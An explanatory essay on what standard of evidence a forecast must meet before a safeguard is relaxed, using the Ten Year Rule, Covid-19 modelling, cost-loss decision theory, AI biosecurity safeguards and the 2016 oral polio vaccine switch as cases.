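# When a forecast justifies relaxing a safeguard: lessons from pandemics and disasters, and a standard of evidence for AI

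## What it means to stand down a safeguard on a forecast

In August 1919 the British War Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Historians call this the Ten Year Rule. It is one of many decisions in which a government, company or public agency relaxes a protection because someone expects the danger to be small, distant or over. Health agencies make such decisions about vaccines, flood authorities about levees and, more recently, AI companies and legislators about controls on AI models.

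A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a vaccine programme, a levee, a stockpile, or a restriction on an AI model. Standing down a safeguard means removing it, scaling it back, or postponing its planned introduction. A forecast is a statement of how likely something is to happen by a given time. It is hard to say when a forecast is good enough to justify standing down a safeguard, since wrongly dropping a protection can have far worse consequences than wrongly keeping it.

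### Removing, scaling back and postponing

On 2 July 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ended its emergency response to H5N1 bird flu. The official reason was that reports of infected animals had declined and nobody had reported a human case since February (Goodman and Owermohle, 2025, *CDC ends emergency response to H5N1 bird flu*). The agency's influenza division continued surveillance in a reduced form. The CDC switched to monthly reports of how many people were monitored and tested, and removed animal infection rates from its website, according to Farm Policy News' *CDC Ends Bird Flu Emergency Response* (2025). California had already ended its emergency declaration in April, and Washington State, which had 11 human cases in 2024, was scaling back its response.

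Removals and reductions of this sort have a date, usually an announcement, and an official whom a journalist can ask to defend the choice. Postponement often has none of these, because nobody loses a protection they already had and officials can postpone a safeguard by not raising the subject. In February 1924 a member of parliament asked the new prime minister whether his government endorsed the ten-year assumption that its two predecessors had followed. According to Hansard (1924), the official record of parliamentary debates, the answer was that the government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction," so the assumption passed to another government without anyone deciding to keep it.

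Four years later Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to make the rule renew itself. The ten years now started again each day until someone countermanded the rule, so planners in 1931 had to assume the same ten years without a major war as planners in 1928. Postponing a safeguard with no end date has much the same effect as removing it, but nobody has to announce the removal. The Cabinet abandoned the rule in March 1932, and even then warned the services not to spend without regard to the country's finances.

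### Forecasts, scenarios and measurements

Strictly speaking, the Ten Year Rule was a planning assumption, not a forecast. Ministers told departments to plan as if no great war were coming, but attached no probability to one. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, rightly objected that nobody could call war impossible for the ten years following any given moment. The assumption still served as a forecast. So it matters which kind of statement a decision is based on, and people regularly confuse four kinds.

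One kind of evidence for standing down a safeguard is a measurement of the present, such as "No human cases since February." Epidemiologists also produce nowcasts, which NFIDD's *Introduction to forecasting*, a set of teaching slides, defines as statements about current trends based on partial data. A measurement alone cannot justify standing down a safeguard. Someone who ends an emergency response because cases are low must also believe that cases will stay low, or that there will be time to react if they rise, and that belief is a forecast even if nobody writes it down.

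A forecast in the strict sense is an answer to a question such as "What will daily Covid-19 cases be in a week?", an example from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls forecasts unconditional predictions. Forecasters still make assumptions about behaviour and policy, but they include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast.

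A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, with no claim that the assumptions will hold. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 6* (2026) gives the examples of better or worse vaccine coverage and of indoor masking being required or not. Runge and colleagues explain that scenario modellers typically give the probability of an outcome if the conditions are met, but not the probability that the conditions will be met.

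A conditional forecast also contains an "if", but the forecaster commits to the result. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, recalls one from early May 2021. If a new coronavirus variant was as transmissible as he and his colleagues estimated, and if the UK's reopening went ahead as planned, the variant would make up most sequenced cases in the country by mid-May. Anyone could check both conditions and then see whether the prediction came true. The boundary with scenarios is thin, and Runge and colleagues class scenario projections as conditional predictions too. The useful difference is that a scenario modeller may present several futures without committing to any of them.

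Getting from conditional statements to a forecast takes an extra step, which is easy to write down. Let *A* be the condition that vaccine uptake stays high. Then

P(outbreak) = P(outbreak | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(outbreak | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a model puts the chance of an outbreak at 2% if uptake stays high and 30% if it does not, and high uptake is 90% likely. The overall forecast is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1, or 4.8%. The 2% is correct if uptake stays high, but a decision maker who relies on it alone understates the overall risk by more than half. Runge and colleagues say that scenarios can be combined in this way only if they cover the full range of uncertainty about the things that matter most and each has a likelihood. Many sets of scenarios meet neither requirement because their designers built them for another purpose, such as comparing two policies.

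The problem is worse for decisions that depend on the distant future. The British government's guidance, *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), says that its models for planning weeks to months ahead are "definitely not forecasts", because forecasts cover only a few days. But a decision to close a vaccine programme or leave a levee unbuilt depends on what is expected to happen over years. A careful modeller can often offer only scenarios for a period that long, and somebody else has to estimate how probable they are.

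A forecast may also depend on an assumption about the safeguard itself. Kucharski points out that carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, whereas people's responses to an epidemic do change its course. A forecast of few infections that assumes restrictions will continue is therefore no evidence that infections will be few once the restrictions end. Readers can miss this when a chart shows the low number without the assumption behind it.

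### How a scenario becomes a forecast

In the autumn of 2020 British modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case" scenarios for Covid-19, which described the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. At the end of October the government used these scenarios to argue publicly for a second lockdown. By then people were overlooking the assumption that there would be no countermeasures. A *Daily Mail* headline called the figure of 4,000 deaths a day an "apocalyptic forecast", and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when events did not match it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the scenarios "were not presented as predictions" but that people often took them for predictions.

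To explain the difference between forecasts and scenarios, the modellers wrote papers for ministers, briefed journalists and later lent two of their number to the government's Covid-19 taskforce. The Inquiry nevertheless found that ministers failed to grasp it. This was partly because a set of scenarios does not provide a single best prediction, which government often prefers, according to Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group. Press coverage also played a part, since reporters generally pick the largest number from the gloomiest scenario, according to the government's modelling guidance.

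The Inquiry itself, like ministers under pressure, dropped the uncertainty from a modelling result, though nobody had set out to mislead. Its executive summary stated that modelling had "established" that an earlier lockdown would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The full report, some 800 pages long, called this an estimate of what "could have" happened. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, a 2026 letter to the statistics regulator, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and attributed the wording to the effort to condense and simplify.

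The 2020 episode pushed towards more protection, so it is not a case of standing down a safeguard. But the same mechanism can just as easily push towards less. A modeller might write that cases will stay low if uptake holds and no new variant arrives. An adviser then reports that the central projection is low, and a minister announces that cases will be low. The hopeful scenario is now treated as a reason to close a testing centre.

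### The two errors and who pays for them

A decision about a safeguard can go wrong in two ways. The columns below are divided by what would happen *without* the safeguard, because that is what a forecast must predict correctly.

| | Serious harm would follow without it | No serious harm would follow without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the safeguard | Error: people suffer a harm that the safeguard would have prevented or reduced | Correct: money, time and freedom saved |
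| Keep the safeguard | Correct: less harm, or none | Error: people go on paying for protection they do not need |

Dropping a needed safeguard usually harms the people exposed to the danger, many of whom had no part in the decision, and the harm may come years later, under a different government. Keeping an unneeded one burdens taxpayers, businesses that must comply, and people who would have gained from whatever it delayed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, notes that harms from too little preparation are vivid and attributable, whereas the losses from too much are often diffuse and delayed, and nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. It also warns that appeals to catastrophe, pressed far enough, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

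That account describes how things look after the event. Beforehand, a safeguard's cost is often easier to see than the harm it prevents, because only the cost appears in this year's budget. Public Health England, the agency responsible for health protection, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to NHS Test and Trace, the pandemic testing and contact-tracing service. The two sums bought different things, and a larger agency would not have made the later spending unnecessary. Still, Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have weakened its ability to act at scale. He compared public health science to an army, which must be ready even when there is no war.

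The two cells in the table's bottom row can look identical, because in both the safeguard is in place and nothing bad happens. A quiet decade behind a levee may mean that the levee held back the water or that the river never rose. A forecaster who treats the quiet as proof that the levee isn't needed is assuming that the river never rose. How sure a forecast must be to justify dropping a safeguard depends on how harmful it would be to drop one that is needed, compared with keeping one that isn't.

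### AI capability forecasts and AI safeguards

An AI capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey, which suggests how unsettled such forecasts can be. A capability evaluation tests what an existing system can do now, with the limits of any such measurement.

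AI companies can safeguard a model by limiting who has access to it, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its use for signs of abuse. They can also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's other controls. Governments can impose legal duties, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents.

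Many of these measures depend on a model's capability because the danger does. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen needs no special protection against that use. Sarma and colleagues write that a model that can help is concerning as soon as it exists, even if it is not yet on sale. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company will manage risk as its models improve, commonly through if-then commitments, under which stronger protections apply if a model reaches a named level of dangerous ability.

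Such a commitment formally requires only an evaluation, but in practice it also needs a forecast, because strong security takes time to build and a company that waits for the test result may have the dangerous model before it has the protection. This is why postponement matters so much for AI. A belief that a capability is years away can delay a security programme or a law without anybody repealing anything. Delay is not always a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Several companies faced a version of it in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Although the tests had not shown that the danger was real, the companies treated the uncertainty as reason enough to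 release the models with additional safeguards.

### Why a list of failures misleads

People write inquiries and books about safeguards dropped too soon, but rarely about a stockpile that a ministry sold and never needed again. Suppose agencies stand down 100 safeguards and five of these decisions end badly. If historians record nine in ten of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, their records will contain on average 4.5 failures and 4.75 successes. A reader would conclude that standing down goes wrong about half the time, when the true rate is 5%. The opposite error, keeping a safeguard after it has outlived its purpose, is even harder to find in the record because it seldom produces an event to investigate.

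Hindsight distorts individual cases too. The assumption behind the Ten Year Rule was correct when it was made in 1919, since Britain fought no great war in the following ten years. The rule has a bad reputation because a great war came in 1939, but the assumption became false only because it was renewed after September 1929, when war was less than ten years away. Historians have also concluded that the rule had little effect on the services' policies before 1924, so it cannot explain the steep fall in military spending just after the First World War. Cases like this can show how a stand-down goes wrong and when somebody might have noticed, but not how often stand-downs fail. Nor does a bad outcome prove that the forecast was unreasonable when people relied on it. If many forecasts correctly put a danger at 5%, about one in twenty will still be followed by harm.

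## How sure a forecast must be, given the cost of each error

Weather economists have studied this trade-off for about a century, because farmers, airlines and road crews face it every week. A road crew that hears of a 10% chance of ice must decide whether to spread grit tonight. Gritting costs the same whatever the weather, and leaving the road ungritted causes a loss only if ice forms. At that probability, whether the crew should grit depends on the ratio of the gritting cost to the possible loss. The same ratio gives a threshold for relaxing a safeguard.

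### The cost-loss rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to protect if the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss if bad weather comes and nobody has prepared. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) gives the rule in this form and cites a derivation that Thompson published with Glenn Brier in 1955. *Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) traces the idea to the meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), the philosopher C. S. Peirce may have made the first analysis of what a weather forecast is worth in money, in 1884.

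A safeguard seldom prevents the whole loss, so the rule needs one more quantity. Let C be the yearly cost of keeping the safeguard, L the loss if the danger comes and there is no safeguard, e the share of that loss that the safeguard prevents, and p the probability that the danger comes this year. With the safeguard, the expected cost of the year is C + p(1 − e)L, since some of the loss still gets through. Without it, the expected cost is pL. Dropping the safeguard is cheaper if

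pL < C + p(1 − e)L.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves peL < C. So a decision maker should stand down only if

p < C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the stand-down threshold, the probability of danger below which keeping a safeguard costs more than it is expected to save. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and would prevent half of a $200 million loss has a threshold of 1%.

Richardson reaches the same result by dividing the cost of protection by the loss that protection can prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss. Thompson surveyed American farms and businesses and estimated their weather losses at $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could have prevented only $5.3 billion. Anyone who used the larger figure for L and left out e would set the threshold at less than half its proper level and keep too many safeguards.

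The rule suits someone who wants the lowest average cost over many years. If a single frost would bankrupt a grower, the grower should light the heaters at a probability below C/L, and Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way. A catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no later years to make up the loss. For anyone averse to such risks, the threshold should therefore be no higher than C/(eL).

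### A worked example from biosecurity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Several other AI capabilities had effects of similar size. Most experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

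The researchers asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median risk in that scenario was 1.25% without safeguards. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of leading models private and blocked jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The calculation here uses this fall of 0.85 percentage points, because the 1.5% risk comes from another scenario. If the safeguards cut the 1.5% risk by the same proportion, their benefit would be a fifth larger.

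If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, lowering its annual risk by 0.85 percentage points prevents 850 expected deaths a year. We can put a dollar value on those deaths using a later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked about outbreaks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equal values each death at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use when they value safety rules. The safeguards are then worth $8.5 billion a year, provided that the capability exists.

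Suppose a forecaster says that the capability is absent. In the rule, p becomes the probability that the forecaster is wrong. L is the expected yearly loss if the capability is present, which is 1.25% of $1 trillion, or $12.5 billion, and e is 0.85/1.25, or 68%. The threshold is therefore C divided by $8.5 billion.

| Yearly cost of the safeguards (C) | Stand-down threshold | How sure "capability absent" must be |
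|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| $100 million | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| $1 billion | 12% | 88% |
| $5 billion | 59% | 41% |
| $10 billion | Above 100% | Drop them even if the capability is present |

These figures depend on the following assumptions:

- An epidemic costs exactly 100,000 deaths, or $1 trillion. The survey's definition sets only a minimum, so the real loss would be larger. If the average epidemic killed a million people, every threshold would fall to a tenth of the value shown.
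- The median expert is right about both the 1.25% and the 0.4%, and these estimates for 2028 apply to the year in question.
- The safeguards achieve nothing if the capability is absent. This favours standing down, because screening DNA orders would also hinder people who have no help from AI.
- C is the cost of the whole package, including what researchers and businesses lose when they cannot download the best models. Someone who wants to drop only one part needs a separate estimate of what that part prevents.
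- The capability does not appear partway through the year, and anyone who drops the safeguards can restore them at the end of it for nothing.
- The decision maker is neutral towards risk and counts everybody's losses equally.

The second assumption is the weakest. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, and the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that mid-2025 models had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. When they were asked to assume that a future trial found a fivefold improvement in novices' success, the median was 0.7%. That is 0.4 points above the original 0.3%, compared with an increase of 0.95 points in the influenza scenario. If the safeguards removed the same share of this smaller increase, they would be worth about $3.6 billion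 a year, and a $1 billion package would require 72% confidence instead of 88%. The table is useful mainly for showing how much the required confidence varies with the cost of the safeguard. A single confidence level for all AI safeguards, such as 95%, would be too low for the cheap ones and too high for the expensive ones.

### Why an accurate forecast may be useless

In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district. He was right 96.6% of the time, but he missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes. Murphy recounts that within months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

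To decide whether to take shelter, a farmer needs to know the risk that remains after each kind of forecast, which neither percentage gives. Of Finley's 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, 23 were wrong, or 0.85%. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were right. A farmer with a threshold of 0.5% should therefore take precautions whatever Finley predicts, since the risk is above that threshold even when he forecasts no tornado, while a farmer with a threshold of 40% should never take them. Finley's forecasts can change a decision only for people whose thresholds lie between 0.85% and 28%.

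Relative economic value is a measure of this usefulness. Richardson starts from the cheaper of two policies that need no forecast, always protecting and never protecting. The measure is the saving that a forecast brings over that policy, divided by the saving that a perfect forecast would bring:

V = (cost with no forecast − cost with this forecast) / (cost with no forecast − cost with a perfect forecast).

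Finley's forecasts are most valuable to someone whose threshold equals the overall frequency of tornadoes, 1.8%, and even that person gets only 52% of the value of a perfect forecast. Modern forecasts also help only some users. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and found that users with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

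For the same reason, if a forecaster is right 95% of the time when they say a capability is absent, someone who needs 98.8% certainty should still keep the safeguard, even if that forecaster is the best in the field. A probability is useful to more people than a plain yes or no, because each of them can compare it with their own threshold. A forecaster who says only "absent" has already chosen a threshold for them, perhaps without knowing what they stand to lose.

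Forecasters who give probabilities may be overconfident. For example, a forecaster might be 99% sure that the capability is absent when the safeguards cost $100 million, as in the table. At face value, the 1% chance of error is just below the threshold, and dropping the safeguards saves $100 million against an expected loss of $85 million. But if this forecaster's statements of 99% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the chance that the capability is present is 10%, the expected loss is $850 million, and dropping the safeguards costs $750 million a year more than it saves. With safeguards that cost $1 billion, the same overconfidence would not change the decision, because 1% and 10% are both below the 12% threshold. It is therefore useful to check first whether a plausible amount of overconfidence would reverse the decision. Richardson notes that users can generally correct a biased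 forecaster by relabelling the probabilities, here by reading 99% as 90%. This requires a long enough track record, and few forecasters of rare events have one.

A low threshold can be hard to defend because it keeps safeguards that usually turn out to be unneeded. If forecasters put a danger at 5% and the threshold is 1.2%, the safeguard should stay, even though the danger won't occur in 19 cases out of 20. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's villagers, who gave up at a false-alarm rate of about two in three, and suggests that they might sensibly have tolerated a rate as high as 90%. But people do stop responding after repeated false alarms, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* describes a version of the model with a penalty for the lost trust. Part of C is therefore the damage that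 an unneeded precaution does to compliance with the next one.

### The value of waiting to learn

The table applies only when a dropped safeguard can be restored, which is not always possible. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights and people have copied them, nobody can make the weights private again.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year. In the standard example, the owner of a forest can clear it for farmland now or decide later, but cannot undo the clearing. If the owner will soon learn how valuable the forest is, an analyst who compares only the average benefits of clearing and preserving it will undervalue preservation. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as the expected gain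 over the better of two commitments made now, either to clear the forest or to preserve it permanently.

The biosecurity example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, there is a 10% chance that the capability is present, and the decision covers ten years. A test at the end of the first year will settle whether the capability is present, and the answer will not change afterward. We ignore interest and count only losses that the safeguards could have prevented.

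If dropping the safeguards is irreversible, dropping them now costs 10% of $8.5 billion in each of ten years, or $8.5 billion in all. Keeping them throughout costs $10 billion. Waiting for the test costs $1 billion in the first year, plus a 10% chance of having to pay for nine more, which comes to $1.9 billion. The value of waiting is therefore $6.6 billion, the amount it saves compared with dropping the safeguards now.

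If the safeguards are easy to restore, dropping them now becomes slightly better than waiting, as the 12% threshold implies. Dropping them costs an expected $0.85 billion in the first year, plus the same 10% chance of nine years' payments, for a total of $1.75 billion. If the decision is irreversible, the threshold falls to 1.3%, the probability at which waiting and dropping the safeguards cost the same. The forecaster must then be 98.7% sure instead of 88%, even though the danger and the price of the safeguards are unchanged.

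Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that none of this requires an aversion to risk. But waiting must bring information. Without the test, dropping the safeguards now would again be better than keeping them for ten years, and a delay would only make the result worse. The value of waiting can also be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

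Officials who want to postpone a safeguard sometimes use the same argument, because the money spent on it may be unrecoverable and the evidence may improve. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example where acting and waiting both have effects that are hard to reverse, since money spent on emission controls is hard to recover and warming that builds up during a delay is hard to undo. The same is true of an AI safeguard if people can copy a dangerous model during the delay. The argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which is often a temporary safeguard with a review date.

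### Whether higher stakes call for more evidence

Under the cost-loss rule, a forecaster supplies the probability p, and a decision maker who knows the costs sets the threshold. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether these two jobs can be separated.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought it reasonable to demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. On this view, an evaluator who reports that an AI model "cannot meaningfully help" with a weapon has made a judgement about acceptable harm as well as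 about the model.

The main reply came from Richard Jeffrey in 1956. He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave its use to others, for whom the consequences of error may be very different. For example, the same vaccine might be given to children or to monkeys, and no single standard of acceptance would suit both uses. Relative economic value supports the same practical advice. If an evaluator reports a 3% chance that the capability is present, both the user with a 12% threshold and the user with a 1% threshold can use that estimate.

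Rudner had anticipated this argument and answered that stating a probability means accepting the claim that this is the probability. Heather Douglas made the objection more concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described toxicologists who disagreed about which slides of rat livers from a dioxin experiment showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Counting too few as tumours risked missing a carcinogen, and counting too many risked needless regulation. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets or whether a half-correct protocol counts as a success.

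Douglas is right that the stakes can properly influence the work before the final report, including how hard an evaluator searches for a capability and which doubtful cases get a second look. But Jeffrey's reply is right that the stakes should not change the reported probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% but reports 5% because an epidemic would be terrible has counted the epidemic's harm twice, because the threshold already includes L.

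### When the argument for caution proves too much

If wrongly relaxing a safeguard does far more harm than wrongly keeping it, C/(eL) is small and the case for keeping the safeguard is strong. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument for AI, along with the case against it. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards. If governments prepare early and it arrives in 2050, they will still have useful testing facilities and trained staff. The case against is that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, concentrate power in a few laboratories, and make it harder to use AI to defend against attacks.

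The RAND team still concludes that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. In reaching that conclusion, it weighs the cost of building evaluation infrastructure too early. The conclusion is sound for cheap safeguards like this one, but it does not automatically apply to a measure that costs a hundred times as much, such as a ban on publishing model weights.

Precautions can also injure people, as a vaccination campaign did in 1976. That February a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that scientists feared was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire US population. No epidemic had appeared beyond the base when vaccination began in October, and none came later. The government stopped the campaign in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome,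 a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Later studies estimated the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 extra cases in total.

The cost-loss rule can seem to justify this programme even if an epidemic was very unlikely. Suppose that 5% of those extra patients died, about 20 people, and that an epidemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, half of whom vaccination would have saved. Counting deaths alone, the programme would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of an epidemic was above 1 in 2,500. But that calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. The government could also have made the vaccine, stored it, and started injections only if a second outbreak appeared. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government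 in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Once a stockpile exists, vaccinating early saves only people who would fall ill before the doses reached them. That might still be many people, because influenza spreads fast, but it is the benefit to weigh against the injuries, and it shrank with every month that passed without a second outbreak.

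In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. It prohibits taking uncertain risks, but regulating and failing to regulate may both cause harm. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others. Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version must apply the same standard of evidence to the precaution as to the danger. A speculative harm from a restriction is then enough to block it if the case for the restriction is equally speculative. This answers the charge of paralysis, because the evidence is seldom equally good on both sides. Steel's version also means accepting Sunstein's main point, that caution is not always safer.

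Steel's requirement means limiting both L and C in the cost-loss rule. To see the problem with L, suppose someone adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance that an AI-assisted epidemic kills all 8 billion people. That adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, nearly ten times the 850 in the worked example, and would justify almost any safeguard that might help. At one in a billion, the addition is 8 deaths a year and hardly matters. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities. Anyone who proposes a larger L should therefore give and justify a probability for that loss, rather than use the probability of a much milder one. If the decision changes only because of a number that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the decision maker should admit that the decision rests on a judgement about extreme risks and not on the forecast.

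L is also limited by what people can pay. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times the world's yearly output. The $10 million figure is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk, and it stops making sense when the total exceeds everything they own. Governments also face more than one possible catastrophe, and if they spent their whole budget on one, they would have nothing left for the others.

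The limit on C is a lower bound. C has to include injuries, delayed treatments and lost defensive uses, measured in the same units as L and held to the same standard of evidence. Suppose the biosecurity safeguards slowed medical research enough that 100 more people died each year. At $10 million a life, C would be $1 billion a year even if the safeguards had no other cost, and a forecaster would need to be only 88% sure that the capability was absent to justify relaxing them. At 850 additional deaths a year, the safeguards would not be worth keeping even if the capability were certainly present.

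## Checking the conditions behind a forecast: the 2016 polio vaccine withdrawal

The oral polio vaccine is a safeguard against paralysis, but it occasionally causes paralysis itself. It contains live but weakened polioviruses, which infect a child's gut and produce immunity. Poliovirus has three types, and until 2016 the standard oral vaccine contained all three. Over two weeks in April of that year, 155 countries and territories replaced it with a version that lacked type 2. Modellers had estimated about a 94% chance of successfully ending oral vaccination if health agencies responded to outbreaks as recommended. By 2024, type 2 viruses descended from the vaccine had paralysed more than 3,300 children.

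### Why keeping the vaccine also did harm

Wild type 2 poliovirus was last detected in 1999, and an international commission certified its eradication in September 2015. But the type 2 component of the vaccine was still paralysing children. In rare cases, the weakened virus in the vaccine regains its strength inside a vaccinated child and paralyses that child or a close contact. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) estimates that the three-type vaccine caused 200 to 400 such cases a year. Sutter attributed 40% of them to type 2 in *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, an earlier article for the World Health Organization (WHO).

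Where few children are immune, the vaccine virus can also pass from child to child for months, until it spreads and paralyses like a wild virus. Between January 2010 and April 2016, these vaccine-derived outbreaks of type 2 virus caused 318 cases in 15 countries, or about 50 a year. Through both kinds of harm, the type 2 vaccine was paralysing roughly 130 to 210 children a year, and the wild virus it was meant to protect against no longer existed.

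The oral vaccine also protected children against the viruses descended from it. Once oral vaccination against type 2 stopped, every newborn would lack gut immunity to it, so withdrawal was safe only if the remaining vaccine viruses died out before too many unprotected children had been born. The alternative, an injected vaccine made from killed virus, cannot start an outbreak and protects the recipient from paralysis, but it does much less to stop the virus from spreading.

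### What the 94% assumed

Kimberly Thompson and colleagues at Kid Risk, a research organisation, built the model behind the forecast. As Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) explain in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, the model divides the world into 710 populations of about 10 million people each. It simulates how polioviruses spread within and between these populations, and how a vaccine virus turns back into a dangerous one over 20 stages. The modellers ran it 1,000 times with different chance events. In 94.3% of the runs, countries eventually controlled every outbreak. In the other 5.7%, total cases reached 50,000, which the modellers treated as a sign that countries would have to bring the oral vaccine back.

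This definition of success is generous, because 3,300 cases would not count as a failure. The figure also covers the later withdrawal of types 1 and 3, so it does not predict the outcome for type 2 alone.

More importantly, the forecast was conditional. The modellers assumed that every country would stop using the type 2 vaccine on the same day, after enough vaccination campaigns to prevent any vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak. They also assumed that if the virus came back by another route, such as a laboratory leak, health workers would begin vaccinating within 45 days of detecting it and run four to six campaigns, each reaching 80% of children under five.

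The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership of health agencies and donors that organised the withdrawal, had its own list of conditions, which overlapped with the modellers'. Molodecky and Sutter compared the main conditions with what was in place.

| Condition | What the plan required | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity to type 2 | High in every area | Known gaps in high-risk areas, and no agreed benchmark for "high" |
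| No continuing outbreaks | No persistent type 2 outbreak | One known outbreak in Borno, Nigeria, and seven that nobody had detected |
| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine | 750 million doses in the initial plan | 519 million doses, of which only 100 million were in vials |
| Injected vaccine | At least one dose in the schedule of every country using the oral vaccine | About half the doses needed |
| Outbreak response | At least five campaigns per outbreak, each aimed at two million people or more | A written protocol; by mid-2017 officials had halved the number and size of campaigns |
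| Old vaccine | All of it destroyed within three months | Leftover stock in several countries; most inspected fewer than 30% of health facilities |

Their full checklist has ten triggers and prerequisites, and they mark six as not met. The four that GPEI did meet were certification that wild type 2 poliovirus had been eradicated, a requirement that countries report type 2 viruses, a sufficient supply of the replacement oral vaccine, and an affordable price for the injected vaccine. None of these showed that anyone could stop an outbreak. Reviews published soon after the withdrawal nevertheless reported that GPEI had largely met its conditions.

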